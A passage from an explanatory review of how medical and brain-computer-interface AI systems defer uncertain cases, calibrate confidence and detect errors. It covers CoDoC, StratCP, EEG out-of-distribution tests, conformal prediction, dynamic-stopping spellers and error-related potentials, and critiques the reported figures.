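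CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the program and the clinicians are right at each score. A designer chooses how to weigh sensitivity against specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians at the scores where their answers would give the better weighted result.

Suppose the program reports "no cancer" for scores around 0.3. If clinicians decided those cases instead, they would find an extra 2% of all cancers but also recall an extra 1% of all healthy women for further tests. Deferral is worthwhile if the two percentages count equally, but not if specificity counts three times as much as sensitivity. This weight plays the same role as the costs in the formula for deferring to a fallible reviewer. In practice, the deferred cases usually have scores in the middle of the range (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools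 for healthcare*).

With few past cases, many cut-offs can look equally good by chance. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates so that one unusual case does not determine where the deferral band begins. A direct search for the best cut-offs gave almost the same results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on new cases when past data were scarce.

The largest breast-screening test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares that process with three settings of CoDoC.

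| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC deferring to this process, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC deferring to this process, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% | About 0.7 |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The first CoDoC setting is the most convincing, since it was at least as good on both measures with a third of the readings. Dvijotham and Cemgil report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about a fifth. The other two settings involve trade-offs. The setting chosen for sensitivity would find about 14 more of the 414 cancers but recall about 250 more healthy women. Deferring to one reader saves the most work but would miss about 13 more cancers than the usual process. Dvijotham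 and colleagues called a measure "non-inferior" if it was no more than five percentage points worse, which is a wide margin for cancer screening.

In a US dataset with a different diagnostic program, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with the same sensitivity as a single reader and cut human readings by 53%. That test set contained only about 30 cancers, so a few more cases could easily change the sensitivity figure. CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every UK reader whose opinions were not used in its training.

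In the tuberculosis test, deferral did not always help. Nearly 24,000 people at three screening centres in Dhaka had a chest X-ray and a genetic test for tuberculosis. Five commercial programs and a group of three radiologists had judged from the X-rays who needed the genetic test. For three of the programs, deferring some cases to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without an important loss of sensitivity. A radiologist had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four people.

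Deferral brought no clear improvement for the two most accurate programs. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC see the test answers and choose up to ten separate bands of scores to defer. Even then, it barely improved on the programs alone. Radiologists were probably still right on some cases that these programs got wrong, but the programs' scores did not separate those cases from the rest. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before setting up a referral process.

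CoDoC's simulated expert is more realistic than one that is always right, but its opinions were recorded beforehand, as in Raghu and colleagues' retinal study. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as "purely theoretical", and CoDoC never sent a deferred case to a clinician. A version for seizure readings would need a better source of true answers than the readings themselves, such as video with a full scalp EEG.

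### An error budget for the cases the system decides

CoDoC improves average results but does not guarantee a maximum error rate among the cases the software decides. StratCP, a 2026 method, lets a clinic set such a limit in advance. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* explains how StratCP divides patients into those whose predictions are reliable enough to act on and those who need more tests or an expert's opinion.

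StratCP uses labelled cases from the same clinical setting to choose the cut-off. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 labelled cases and 1,000 new patients, and accepts an error rate of up to 5% among the patients it acts on. With a cut-off of 0.90, 300 new patients qualify. If the model was wrong on 12 of the labelled cases that scored above 0.90, the clinic can expect about 12 errors among the 300, or 4%. With a cut-off of 0.85, 400 new patients qualify, but the model was wrong on 25 labelled cases that scored above 0.85, which implies an error rate of about 6%. The clinic therefore cannot lower the cut-off that far. The exact method adds a small correction for the limited number of labelled cases.

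Each remaining patient gets a set of possible diagnoses built to include the true one 95% of the time. An ordinary conformal guarantee holds only on average across all patients, so StratCP calibrates these sets only on labelled cases that it would also have deferred. It can also use medical guidelines to group related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of an eye disease, to make the set more useful for planning the next test.

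Tests of StratCP used stored eye images and tissue slides from brain tumours. With 39 possible eye conditions and a 5% limit on errors, StratCP selected an average of 119 patients, of whom 4.8% had a wrong diagnosis. Standard conformal prediction selected 98, of whom 4.0% had a wrong diagnosis. StratCP's advantage was clearer for a gene mutation that helps classify brain tumours. Of the patients it identified as having the mutation, 4.6% did not have it, compared with 9.6% for the standard method, which exceeded the limit.

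Acting on the slide alone could avoid some genetic tests. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik project from stored cases that this would save an estimated 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case for one common type of brain tumour. Trials with new patients are still to come. The experiments measured only whether the deferred patients' sets contained the right diagnosis, not whether a doctor who received a set then chose correctly.

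The 5% limit is an average over many groups of patients, so the error rate in any one group can be higher. It also depends on the labelled cases resembling the new ones. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested the same kind of selection on molecules, with a limit of 20% errors. Predictions were wrong for 16.5% of the selected molecules when the labelled molecules were of the same new types as the test molecules, but for 30.3% when the labelled molecules came from the older training types.

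A strict error limit can also leave the system with no cases to decide. With the well-matched molecules and a 10% limit, the method selected nothing in two thirds of the runs. An EEG clinic that set a very low limit might still have to read every recording in full after labelling several hundred cases to calibrate the system.

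## Tests on new patients, noisy signals and unfamiliar brain states

Researchers test whether confidence falls with accuracy by altering recordings, leaving one kind of brain activity out of the training data, or trying a decoder on new people. If confidence does fall, the system defers more cases to clinicians, and the decisions it keeps can stay reliable. If confidence stays high while accuracy falls, the system fails silently, as described earlier. In most of these experiments, confidence fell too little to be a useful warning. The remedies that helped with new people usually needed labelled EEG from them.

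### Altered recordings that pass the threshold

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, used two of the largest public EEG collections. One has hospital recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists labelled normal or abnormal. The other covers 1,122 people whom neurologists diagnosed as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. For each collection, the researchers trained a network to predict the label from two seconds of EEG. They then altered the test recordings in five ways that resemble mistakes or equipment differences in a clinic:

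- They raised the sampling rate from 100 to as many as 200 samples a second without telling the network, which made the waves look slower and smoother.
- They swapped electrodes, from two of the 19 up to all of them.
- They changed the reference, the point against which an EEG machine measures every voltage.
- They filtered out slow activity, below 2, 4 or 8 Hz.
- They filtered out fast activity, above 45, 30 or 15 Hz.

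Each altered piece has an unaltered twin with the same label, so any loss of accuracy must come from the alteration.

The researchers compared eight scores meant to flag unfamiliar input. Four come from the classifier itself, including plain confidence. The other four come from a separate generative model, which learns from unlabelled EEG what ordinary recordings look like. The best of these was Signal in the Noise (SITN), which Bomatter and Gouk had developed with a colleague. Its generative model learns a reversible path from random noise to EEG. SITN sends each new piece of EEG back along that path and tests whether it turns into ordinary random noise, as familiar EEG does. Unfamiliar EEG leaves a pattern that fails the test.

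The table shows how often each score marked an altered piece as less familiar than an unaltered one, in random pairs from the first collection. Guessing would give 50%.

| Alteration | Plain confidence | SITN |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 38% | 99% |
| Two electrodes swapped | 55% | 75% |
| All electrodes shuffled | 53% | 94% |
| Reference moved to the top of the head | 52% | Over 99% |
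| Activity below 2 Hz removed | 51% | 60% |
| Activity below 8 Hz removed | 45% | 87% |
| Activity above 15 Hz removed | 51% | 99% |

The classifier's confidence alone detected altered EEG segments about as well as guessing. It did worse when the sampling rate was doubled, because the classifier tended to be more confident about the altered segments. SITN detected most of the large changes but often missed the mildest filter. The results on the dementia dataset were similar.

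A simpler use of the generative model, treating EEG as unfamiliar when it has a low probability under a model of ordinary EEG, failed badly. When the researchers removed activity above 15 Hz, the altered piece had a lower probability than the original in under 2% of pairs. The model gives high probabilities to simple signals, and the highest went to pieces in which the channels were completely flat. A clinic that relied on this score could therefore mistake the flat signal from a dead electrode for normal EEG.

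### Why one check is not enough

Bomatter and Gouk then combined SITN with a confidence threshold. They set SITN to flag about 1% of ordinary recordings and rejected any piece whose corrected confidence was below 60%. The table rescales their results to 1,000 pieces of EEG, half of them with the doubled sampling rate.

| Check | Pieces the system decides | Errors among them | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
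| None | 1,000 | 325 | 32.5% |
| Confidence only | 892 | 274 | 30.7% |
| SITN only | 495 | 96 | 19.3% |
| Both | 437 | 69 | 15.9% |

The classifier was right on 80.5% of the unaltered pieces, so it must have been right on only about 54.5% of the altered ones, hardly better than chance. The confidence threshold still accepted about 90% of the altered pieces, compared with 88% of the unaltered ones. A clinic watching only its deferral rate would have seen it drop from 12% to 11% while the selective error nearly doubled, from 16% to 31%. These real recordings show the same pattern as the invented clinic described earlier.

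SITN let through only about one altered piece in 200. On unaltered recordings, however, it raised accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the confidence threshold. The generative model does not learn the border between normal and abnormal EEG, so it can accept a borderline recording as familiar. Confidence depends on distance from that border, so an altered recording that lands far on the wrong side can get a high score. Even on ordinary data, accuracy dropped again among the pieces with the highest confidence scores.

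Neither check needs labelled data from the new patient. SITN needs unlabelled EEG from the familiar setting, and the correction to the confidence scores needs labelled cases from that setting. SITN already outperformed the classifier's own scores when trained on five pieces of EEG from each of 25 people. Adding people helped more than adding pieces from the same people.

Using both checks could also help a clinic decide who should receive a rejected case. A neurologist may be able to interpret a familiar recording on which the classifier has low confidence, while a technician can correct a file with the wrong sampling rate and run the classifier again. Bomatter and Gouk's system only abstains, so its value with human readers is unknown. Some of its rejections would also be unnecessary. In the dementia task, for instance, SITN easily detected the removal of fast activity, although this harmed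 accuracy less than other alterations did.

### An unfamiliar person may still be easy to decode

Differences between people's EEG signals are subtler than the effect of a wrong sampling rate. Bomatter and Gouk trained a left-versus-right decoder on one of the nine volunteers in the widely used BCI Competition 2a dataset, then tested it on that person's second session and on the other eight people. SITN was the only method that clearly separated the person used for training from the other eight.

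The decoder was considerably less accurate for six of the eight new people than for the original user, but more accurate for the other two. A system that used SITN to reject unfamiliar users would have excluded those two. Ranking by plain confidence correctly placed them as the most familiar, but the person ranked third was one for whom the decoder did worse than chance. These figures are only an illustration because the decoder was trained on one person, but neither score could replace a short calibration session in which the new user imagines movements on cue.

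The comparison between hospitals was also ambiguous. When trained on the larger clinical collection, SITN could barely tell the two collections' recordings apart (under 55% of pairs). When trained on the smaller one, it did so in 74% of pairs. One explanation is that the larger collection already contains most of the variety in the smaller one. If so, whether a second hospital counts as unfamiliar depends on how varied the training data is.

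### Movements the decoder does not know

A motor imagery decoder has to pick one of its commands even when the user is doing something else. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by training each person's decoder on three of four movements and adding the fourth at test time. It used three datasets with 83 people in total. In one, participants made real movements instead of imagining them.

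Monte Carlo (MC) dropout was the most reliable of the seven methods compared. It runs the same trial through the network 50 times, each time with random parts switched off, and averages the probabilities. The more evenly the average is spread over the movements, the more uncertain the decoder is. The table shows how often a random trial of the unfamiliar movement got a higher uncertainty than a random trial of a familiar one, for the median test in each dataset.

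| Dataset | Plain confidence | Five networks averaged | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 people, imagined movements | 55% | 54% | 60% |
| 12 people, real movements | 55% | 58% | 74% |
| 62 people, imagined movements | 67% | 69% | 68% |

These results are better than chance, but they would make a poor safeguard. Image classifiers often have very low uncertainty for familiar objects, so high uncertainty helps identify an unfamiliar one. EEG decoders have high uncertainty even for familiar movements, and for many participants in these experiments, it was higher for a movement in the training data than for a new one.

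Mulder and colleagues also found that decoders that were better at telling familiar movements apart were better at detecting unfamiliar ones. In the largest dataset, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.83 for MC dropout. Improving a decoder should therefore also improve its detection of unfamiliar movements, but for now this method gives the least protection to the users with the most decoding errors.

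In the largest dataset, rest and movements of both hands were easier to recognise as unfamiliar than movements of one hand. The left and right hands produce roughly mirror-image patterns, so a decoder trained on one may have difficulty distinguishing the other from it. Capping unusually strong activity inside the network, a technique from image recognition, generally did not help because familiar EEG trials often produced stronger activity than unfamiliar ones.

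The method requires labelled trials of the known movements from each user, but no examples of the unfamiliar one. In the nine-person dataset, it used 108 training trials of each known movement per person.

### When the user is not giving a command

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the decoder when a trial begins. The user rests most of the time and imagines a movement only now and then. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, designed a system for this situation and tested it by replaying recordings as a continuous stream. Every eighth of a second, the system takes the latest two seconds of EEG and makes up to three decisions:

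1. One network decides whether the user is resting. If so, nothing happens.
2. If not, a second network chooses between left and right and calculates how unfamiliar the signal is.
3. The system sends the command only if the unfamiliarity score is below a limit.

The first network classified about 80% of windows correctly in both datasets. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers left out the half second after each imagined movement, when rest and imagery are hardest to separate. If the network mistook one in five resting windows for imagery, it would pass 96 a minute to the second network, although neighbouring windows overlap and many would belong to the same false detection.

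To test the second network, the researchers used imagined movements of the feet or tongue as unfamiliar activity. Plain confidence gave the unfamiliar movement the lower score in 50% of pairs in a dataset of nine people and 56% in one of four. The researchers' own score, TempDens, adds up three measurements:

- how weakly the network's raw outputs support either command
- how far the signal lies from the user's training examples, using the network's internal description of each signal
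- how abruptly that description changes over three successive windows

The last one relies on the overlap between windows. While a user keeps imagining the same movement, the description should change smoothly.

TempDens ranked 70% of pairs correctly in the first dataset and 86% in the second. Distance from the training examples alone ranked 69% and 81% correctly, so most of the improvement came from replacing confidence with distance. The raw outputs alone did little better than guessing. Results varied widely between people, from 51% to 92% in the nine-person dataset.

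Even with 86% of pairs ranked correctly, the system would be hard to use. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar movements follow bell curves of equal width, a limit strict enough to stop 90% of the unfamiliar movements would also block about 41% of genuine commands. With 70% of pairs ranked correctly, stopping the same share of unfamiliar movements would block about 71% of genuine commands.

Liu and colleagues trained the networks on one or two earlier sessions from the same person, so each user must also provide labelled data. For unfamiliar activity, they tested only other imagined movements, made on cue. Brain activity during conversation, distraction, strong emotion or a sudden noise may look quite different, and the researchers list such states and live use as future work.

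### Repairing confidence with a single number

Large pretrained models can be badly overconfident on a new user. In *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures*, Zhou and Roy (2026) audited two such models, LaBraM and CBraMod, on the nine volunteers in the 2a dataset. They chose all settings using data from each person's first session and tested the models on the second.

The researchers corrected the confidence scores by temperature scaling. A tuned conventional network needed a temperature of about 1.03, which is almost no correction. The pretrained models, whose main parts were not trained further, needed average temperatures of 3.5 to 9.5. With four movements to choose from, a temperature of 5 can lower a confidence of 98% to 48%. For one to four of the nine people, depending on the set-up, the best temperature reached the researchers' upper limit of 20.

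After the correction, which fits a single number, CBraMod's ECE was 0.10 to 0.12, within the range of the tuned conventional networks on this dataset (0.10 to 0.14). Confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of ten percentage points or more, though some of that gap may be chance, since each person had fewer than 300 test trials.

The correction could not make the decoder more accurate. CBraMod was right on 48% of trials even after the researchers retrained it for each user, while the best conventional network was right on 70%. Pretrained models did better than this in the large benchmark described earlier. On a second dataset with only two movements, CBraMod came close to the best conventional network, with 81% accuracy compared with 85%.

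Low accuracy limits how useful a confidence threshold can be, even with perfect calibration. A perfectly calibrated decoder that is right on 48% of trials has an average confidence of 48%. With four movements to choose from, its confidence can't fall below 25%, so at most 42% of trials can reach an 80% threshold, and the user would have to repeat most commands.

Temperature scaling also requires labels. Zhou and Roy fitted it on about 58 labelled trials from each person's first session, in addition to about 230 for training. To try to avoid this, *GRAFT-EEG* (2026) fitted the correction on other datasets. It reports that average ECE on five new datasets fell from 0.062 to 0.047 without any labels from them, but calibration got worse on two of the five. A clinic would have to label some of its own patients' data to find out whether calibration had got worse for them.

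### Conformal sets for new patients

EEG from a new patient may not be exchangeable with the labelled cases used for tuning, in which case the conformal guarantee no longer applies. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of conformal prediction on telling normal from abnormal EEG and on sorting short events into six types, such as spikes, eye movements and other artefacts.

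The standard version uses one cut-off for everyone. A personalised version calculates a new cut-off for each piece of EEG, giving the most weight to the labelled pieces that resemble it. On the six-type task with a target of 80%, the standard sets included the true label only 53% of the time, while the personalised sets included it 87% of the time. The standard sets averaged 0.90 labels and the personalised sets 1.22. Because the standard average was below one, at least a tenth of those sets must have been empty, and a clinic would have to defer those cases too.

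This gain of 34 percentage points doesn't apply to new patients. The researchers measured it after pooling all the pieces of EEG and dividing them at random, so the same patient could appear in both the tuning and test data. When they kept the test patients separate, all four versions fell well short of the target on the six-type task and missed it by less on the normal-versus-abnormal task. In that test, the personalised sets were smaller than the standard ones, and probably too small for such unfamiliar data.

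The 53% is also hard to explain. A random division makes the tuning and test pieces exchangeable, so the standard method should have reached about 80% however poor the classifier was. Differences between patients cannot account for the shortfall. The cause may be an error in the code or an unreported difference between the two sets. Until someone finds it, the improvement is weak evidence that personalised calibration solves the problem of patient differences.

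If the personalised method works when the tuning data include the same patient, a clinic would first need an expert to label some of each new patient's EEG, though the experiment does not show how much. Another version, which reweights the old labelled cases to resemble the new ones, needs no new labels but was no better than the standard method. The researchers attribute this to how hard it is to estimate the right weights from complex EEG data.

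*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the inclusion rate for models predicting kidney disease risk fell to 22–25% in a new hospital population, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single label to at least 99% of patients. A system that acted on every single-label set from these two models would have decided almost every case and been wrong on about three quarters of them.

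The kidney study recommends monitoring the inclusion rate as a warning sign, which a clinic can do only if it learns the true diagnoses. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting a new labelled set for each setting. If only the mix of diagnoses has changed and the clinic knows the new mix from its records, it can reweight the old cases instead.

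### Missed seizures that look certain

Disagreement between several networks can warn of errors better than one network's confidence. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) compared the two on brain tumour scans with simulated changes in image quality. A single model's confidence stayed flat as its accuracy fell, while disagreement among three networks changed more clearly. A similar check was much less useful for the seizures that an EEG detector missed.

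*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) tested a published seizure detector on original and altered hospital EEG recordings. On the original recordings, the detector found 57% of seizures and gave 16.7 false alarms a day. With added random noise as strong as the EEG, it found 36% of seizures and gave 1.5 false alarms a day. Ward staff might well welcome fewer false alarms, although the detector would be missing many more seizures.

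To measure uncertainty in ten people, the researchers ran the detector five times with random parts switched off and counted the votes for "seizure" at each moment. In the original recordings, moments from missed seizures received an average of 3.8% of the votes, hardly more than ordinary background EEG (2.8%). One vote out of five is already 20%, so all five runs agreed on "no seizure" for at least four fifths of those moments, on average across recordings. False alarms received 76% of the votes, which is also fairly consistent support. A clinic that deferred only the moments with split votes would leave most of the missed seizures undetected. The votes require no labels from a new patient, but they cannot replace random checks of the EEG that the detector dismissed.

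Some of the other results in *RobustSeiz* are less trustworthy. When the researchers blanked two electrodes, the detector found no seizures. Blanking the same electrodes hardly changed the votes in the five-run test, however, so the complete failure may be a fault in the set-up. *RobustSeiz* advises treating extreme electrode loss as a test of the configuration. Four different frequency filters left every reported detection figure unchanged, yet roughly doubled to quadrupled the share of seizure votes in the five-run test. It is doubtful that the filters reached the detector in the main experiment, so the unchanged figures are not good evidence of robustness.

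### Rare conditions in hospital records

Rejecting uncertain cases can fail to help even when the data have not changed. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to recognise 25 conditions in intensive care patients from their medical records and chest X-rays. The main model gave a patient with a condition a higher score than one without it in 74% of pairs. When the researchers rejected uncertain cases, the figure for the remaining cases fell to 71%, averaged over many rejection thresholds.

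This problem was not visible in the overall ECE, which was only 2.1%. But among patients who had a condition, the average gap between the model's probability and the truth was 49 percentage points, compared with 9 points among patients who did not. The larger this gap was for a condition, the less rejection helped, and the same was true of two other models that combined records and X-rays in different ways. A hospital could therefore use labelled past cases to find the conditions for which a threshold is unlikely to work.

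The researchers interpret the gap as overconfidence about rare conditions, but it could have another cause. Suppose 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a 7% probability of having it. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but the gap is 93 points among patients who have the condition. The figures for upper respiratory disease are similar, with a gap of 92 points among patients who had it, 6 points among the others and an overall ECE of 0.7%. In such cases, the main problem is that the model barely distinguishes patients who have the condition from those who don't. Its output is a high-confidence "no" for nearly everyone, so a confidence threshold accepts those answers instead of deferring them to clinicians.

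The results of both remedies fit this explanation. Temperature scaling left the ranking after rejection at 71%. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised it to 76%, but the overall ECE rose from 2.1% to 4.9%, and few individual conditions improved reliably. Neither remedy needs labels from the new patient, but both need enough labelled past cases of each rare condition. A seizure detector would therefore need a large collection of recorded seizures, including the kinds it tends to miss.

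## Live trials with brain-computer interface users

In a live session, the user sees what the system does and can respond. If the system withholds a command, they can try again, and if it carries out the wrong one, their EEG may show that they noticed. Some live systems therefore keep collecting EEG until the confidence score is high enough to act on, and others cancel a command when the user's EEG shows a response to an error.

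### Spellers that keep flashing until they are confident

Many spellers use the P300, a brain response to a rare event among more frequent ones. The user watches a grid of characters and counts the flashes of the one they want to type. A single response is hard to tell from background EEG, so a conventional speller repeats the flashes a fixed number of times and adds up the evidence. With dynamic stopping, the speller instead types a character as soon as its probability passes a threshold.

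Mainsah, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing BCI communication rates with dynamic stopping towards more practical use*, tested this with ten people who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away voluntary movement and often speech. The grid had 36 characters, which flashed in groups of three to five, four flashes a second. The speller worked as follows:

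1. Every character starts with a probability of 1/36.
2. After each flash, a classifier turns the next 0.8 seconds of EEG into a score.
3. The speller multiplies the probability of each character in the flashed group by how common that score was, in training, after flashes of the wanted character. It multiplies the other probabilities by how common the score was after all other flashes, then rescales them to add up to one.
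4. When one character reaches 0.90, the speller types it.

Suppose four characters flash together first, and the resulting score is three times as common when the flash includes the wanted character as when it doesn't. The probability of each of the four rises from 2.8% to 6.8%, and that of each of the other 32 falls to 2.3%. Another version set the starting probabilities from the previous letter, so after "q", "u" started with a much higher probability than the other characters.

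Participants copied six-letter words in three sessions on different days, without correcting mistakes. Each person spelled 36 characters with each method, in random order.

| | Fixed number of flashes | Dynamic stopping | Dynamic stopping with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 36 characters | 21.0 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Time per character, including a 3.5-second pause | 35 seconds | 17.5 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
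| Accuracy | 79.4% | 75.4% | 76.4% |

Dynamic stopping halved the time. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but accuracy varied so much between the ten people that the trial could have missed a real loss of a few points.

Even if a loss of that size were real, dynamic stopping would still be faster overall. Users have to delete wrong characters, so if selections are right with probability p and deletions are equally reliable, each selection adds an average of 2p − 1 lasting characters. At the average accuracies in the table, a user would need about 59 seconds per lasting character with the fixed method and 34 seconds with dynamic stopping.

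### A threshold that does not always apply

The speller in the ALS trial never abstained. If no character had reached a probability of 0.90 after seven rounds of flashes (31.5 seconds), it typed the most probable one anyway.

Seven of the ten participants selected 85–100% of characters correctly. The other three may have been too inaccurate to communicate effectively, according to Mainsah and colleagues, who cite a recommended minimum accuracy of 70%. These three participants had weak P300 responses, so many of their selections probably reached the time limit. The probabilities can also be too high because the calculation treats each flash as separate evidence, even though the 0.8 seconds of EEG after one flash also contain the responses to the next three.

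Chow's rule suggests that, at the time limit, it would be better for the speller to type its best guess only if the probability that it is correct is at least 0.5, and otherwise to type nothing and start again. The cut-off is 0.5 because a withheld character requires one more selection, while a wrong one requires two, a deletion and a new attempt. If users mind a wrong letter more than the lost time, the cut-off should be higher.

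*A Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface-Based Mail Client* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2013) reports a live test, with six healthy people, of an email program that included a similar speller. The speller ran at least three rounds of flashes and at most eight, stopping within that range once the best character's score was far enough ahead of the second best. When the cursor reached a button or link, it stopped for two seconds. The user could then accept the target by watching a flashing "stop" button or reject it by continuing to imagine a hand movement.

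With this program, most participants could open, answer and send an email with an attachment within 450 seconds. By hand, the same task took 57 seconds on average.

*A Multifunctional Brain-Computer Interface Intended for Home Use* describes a prototype that used dynamic stopping to limit false selections and was evaluated with both healthy people and potential end users. It recommends adding a way to prevent selections when the user is not paying attention, which means detecting when the user intends no command.

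### The brain's response to a mistake

When a wrong command passes the confidence threshold, the user can often see that it was wrong. Noticing a mistake produces an error-related potential, a brief, involuntary change in the EEG. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* notes that this response can follow errors by the user, another person, a robot or an AI system.

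A speller can check its output by showing the selected letter, recording the EEG that follows and deleting the letter if a second decoder detects an error-related potential. The user thus reviews accepted commands without taking any deliberate action.

An alternative is a "backspace" command, but *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* points out that the user has to send it through the same unreliable decoder. In a motor imagery system, reserving an imagined movement for this command also uses up one of the few movements that the decoder can distinguish.

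In *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012) tested automatic cancellation live with eleven people. The error detector was right 89.1% of the time, and spelling became 49% faster on average. People who spelled inaccurately gained most. The 89.1% counts both mistakes caught and correct letters left alone, so it does not show how often the detector cancelled correct letters. If a speller is right 90% of the time, a detector that never cancels anything is also 90% accurate. In pairs of one wrong and one correct letter, the detector gave the wrong letter a higher error score about 90% of the time, which is a more informative result.

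There is less evidence from people with severe disabilities. Spüler, Bensch and colleagues (2012) reported that using error-related potentials online improved performance with a P300 speller, both in healthy users and in people with severe motor impairment. But *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials* found that the error signal was weaker relative to background EEG in people with spinal cord injury than in matched controls, and predicts that automatic correction will work less well for them.

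### When automatic undo makes things worse

A recent experiment gives separate figures for caught mistakes and false cancellations, though it used electrodes inside the skull. In *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, Weger and colleagues recorded from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted for medical monitoring. Participants made real grasping movements to steer a car between lanes in a racing game. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026), a newsletter article on the published version, reports that two of the ten participants played with live correction.

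For those two players, the detector used the first second of brain activity after each lane change. At the chosen setting, it caught about 75% of the unwanted changes and wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct ones. When it detected an error, the car returned to its previous lane. The players' pooled game results improved, but the change differed between them. The detector could correct unwanted lane changes but not commands that the decoder had missed.

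Whether such a detector helps depends on how often the original commands are wrong. Let p be that error rate, t the share of wrong commands the detector catches and f the share of correct commands it cancels. If there are only two possible commands, so that undoing one gives the other, BCI, Decoded calculates the new error rate as

p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the mistakes that remain, and the second is the correct commands that the detector spoils. With t = 75% and f = 5%, the results are:

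| Errors before correction | Errors after correction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 7.0% |
| 25% | 10.0% |

The break-even point is p = f/(t + f), which is 6.25% here. Below that point, the detector adds more errors than it removes because there are so many correct commands it can wrongly cancel.

The same break-even point applies to a speller, even though deleting a wrong letter does not supply the right one, because a correct deletion saves the user one selection and a false deletion adds one. At a 25% error rate, the detector would save about 19 selections and add about 4 for every 100 letters, not counting the time spent waiting for the brain's response.

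This explains why inaccurate spellers gained most in the trial by Schmidt and colleagues. However, users with high error rates benefit only if their brain responses to errors are also clear. *Differences in Characteristics* describes an experiment by Margaux and colleagues in which the detector rarely flagged correct letters for people with larger brain responses. These people made fewer spelling mistakes, but the system corrected those mistakes more efficiently.

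A confidence threshold and an error detector can also work poorly together. If a speller's probabilities are calibrated and it types only letters with a probability of at least 0.95, at most 5% of the typed letters will be wrong. This error rate is below the break-even point in the example, so adding the detector would increase the number of mistakes. A designer could set the detector to cancel a selection only when the evidence of an error is very strong, or use it only for selections that barely passed the threshold.

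### Reading responses to an AI system's mistakes

*Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, October 2026) describes a system that detects a "that's not what I meant" response in the EEG. The research behind it is *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity*, which Xin Xu and colleagues published online in August 2026. According to KAIST, the South Korean university where Xu works, the researchers recorded EEG from people watching an AI system perform tasks. The EEG differed depending on whether the system had misunderstood the person's goal or pursued the right goal in an unexpected way.

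Distinguishing a wrong route from a wrong goal could make a correction more useful than a simple undo. A robot that is fetching a drink the person wants, but by an odd route, should change the route. If the person instead wanted the cup moved out of the way, the robot needs to infer the goal again.

People in the experiment watched the AI system, but the reported benefit of feeding their responses back to it comes from simulations. In the simulations, the method adapted faster than existing ones when the person's goal suddenly changed or some of the brain feedback was missing. KAIST describes the correction as happening in real time, but the simulations do not show how often a live system would change course even though the person was satisfied.

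### Devices that are already moving

An error response comes after the command, so it is useful only if there is still time to reverse the action. The racing game allowed enough time, because players had about three to four seconds to avoid an obstacle and the car could not change lanes again for three seconds. A wheelchair moving at half a metre per second would travel 50 centimetres before the same detector collected the one second of signal it needs. The wheelchair would need sensors that stop it for obstacles without waiting for the user's error response.

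*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* reports live tests with implanted electrodes in which a classifier detected periods of faulty control from motor cortex activity. Some of the signal appeared before the movement had visibly gone off course, possibly because users could already tell that it would. Such an early warning would leave more time to act. Damping the errors improved the success rate and made the task seem easier, especially when control was initially poor.

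Both experiments used signals recorded inside the skull, which are much clearer than scalp EEG. Neither tested a wheelchair, where an unnecessary stop could leave the user in a doorway or halfway across a road.

### Strict thresholds in muscle-controlled prostheses

Prosthetic hands and arms often use electromyography (EMG), which records muscle activity through the skin. EMG differs from EEG, but users face a similar choice between a device that moves when it shouldn't and one that responds late or not at all.

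Shinde, Shete and Mehendale (2026), in *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control*, tested a system with two safeguards. It rejects a short stretch of signal if the classifier's confidence is too low, then takes a majority vote over several successive stretches before it moves the arm. They recorded three hand and wrist gestures from 13 healthy adults and compared the system with and without the safeguards on the same data.

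| | Without safeguards | With both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| False movements | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| Command changes per second | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Signal rejected | None | 18.4% |
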